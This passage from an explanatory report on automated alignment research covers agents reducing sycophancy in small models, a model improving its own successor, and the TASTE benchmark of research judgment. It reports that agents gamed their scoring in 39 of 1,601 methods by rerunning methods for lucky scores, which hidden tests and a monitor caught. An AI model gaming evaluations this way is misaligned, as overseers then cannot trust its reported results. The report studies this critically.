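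The people had a serious disadvantage because they submitted their ideas without seeing how those ideas performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. It does show that cheap instances can try far more methods than a person would, provided that each trial is quick and scored automatically.

The project also gives some early evidence on Trammell's argument. Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents different starting ideas from human researchers, the results did not improve, so the repetition may have done little harm here. Sharing results seems to have mattered more. With the forum, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 17.1% without it.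 Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an automated behaviour test to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. The trial covered only the ten measured behaviours, but it came closer than the work on small models to AI improving its own successor.

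### Why clear scores matter

Chen and colleagues' agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became the team's chosen method, because the scoring program was separate, the final tests were hidden from the agents, and a monitor read their work afterwards.

With a reliable score, nobody has to read these agents' failed attempts, just as with Lean in mathematics. The agents can also see within the hour whether an idea worked, and build on it if it did.

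Epoch's test also had clear measurements, but these were not enough, because a score helps an agent choose among its ideas but doesn't give it better ones. The models in that test had to improve on a strong existing method with something new, whereas the alignment agents started with small models that behaved badly and could borrow freely from published research.

Much of AI research has no such score. Someone has to decide which experiments are worth the compute before running them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can make that decision. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers had confidently rated one much higher than the other, and models had to pick the one the researchers preferred.

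The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time, so even Fable 5's result could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on other benchmarks, scored near chance.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people. The human ratings are only opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

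When generating ideas costs almost nothing, a weak judge of those ideas is a serious problem. If a million instances each write a proposal and the company can test only a hundred, nearly all the value comes from choosing the right hundred.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more dangerous outcome. When a research question is vague and its answer is hard to check, AIs doing the research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI instances notice. A company might then release a model it wrongly believes is safe, even if everyone involved, including the AI, is honest.

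Researchers could make some of these vague questions measurable by writing new benchmarks, but a good benchmark may be slow to run. Chen and colleagues note that some bad behaviour might appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test takes three days and each new idea depends on the last result, 50 rounds take 150 days, however many instances are available. At half an hour per round, as in Chen and colleagues' training runs, 50 rounds take about a day.
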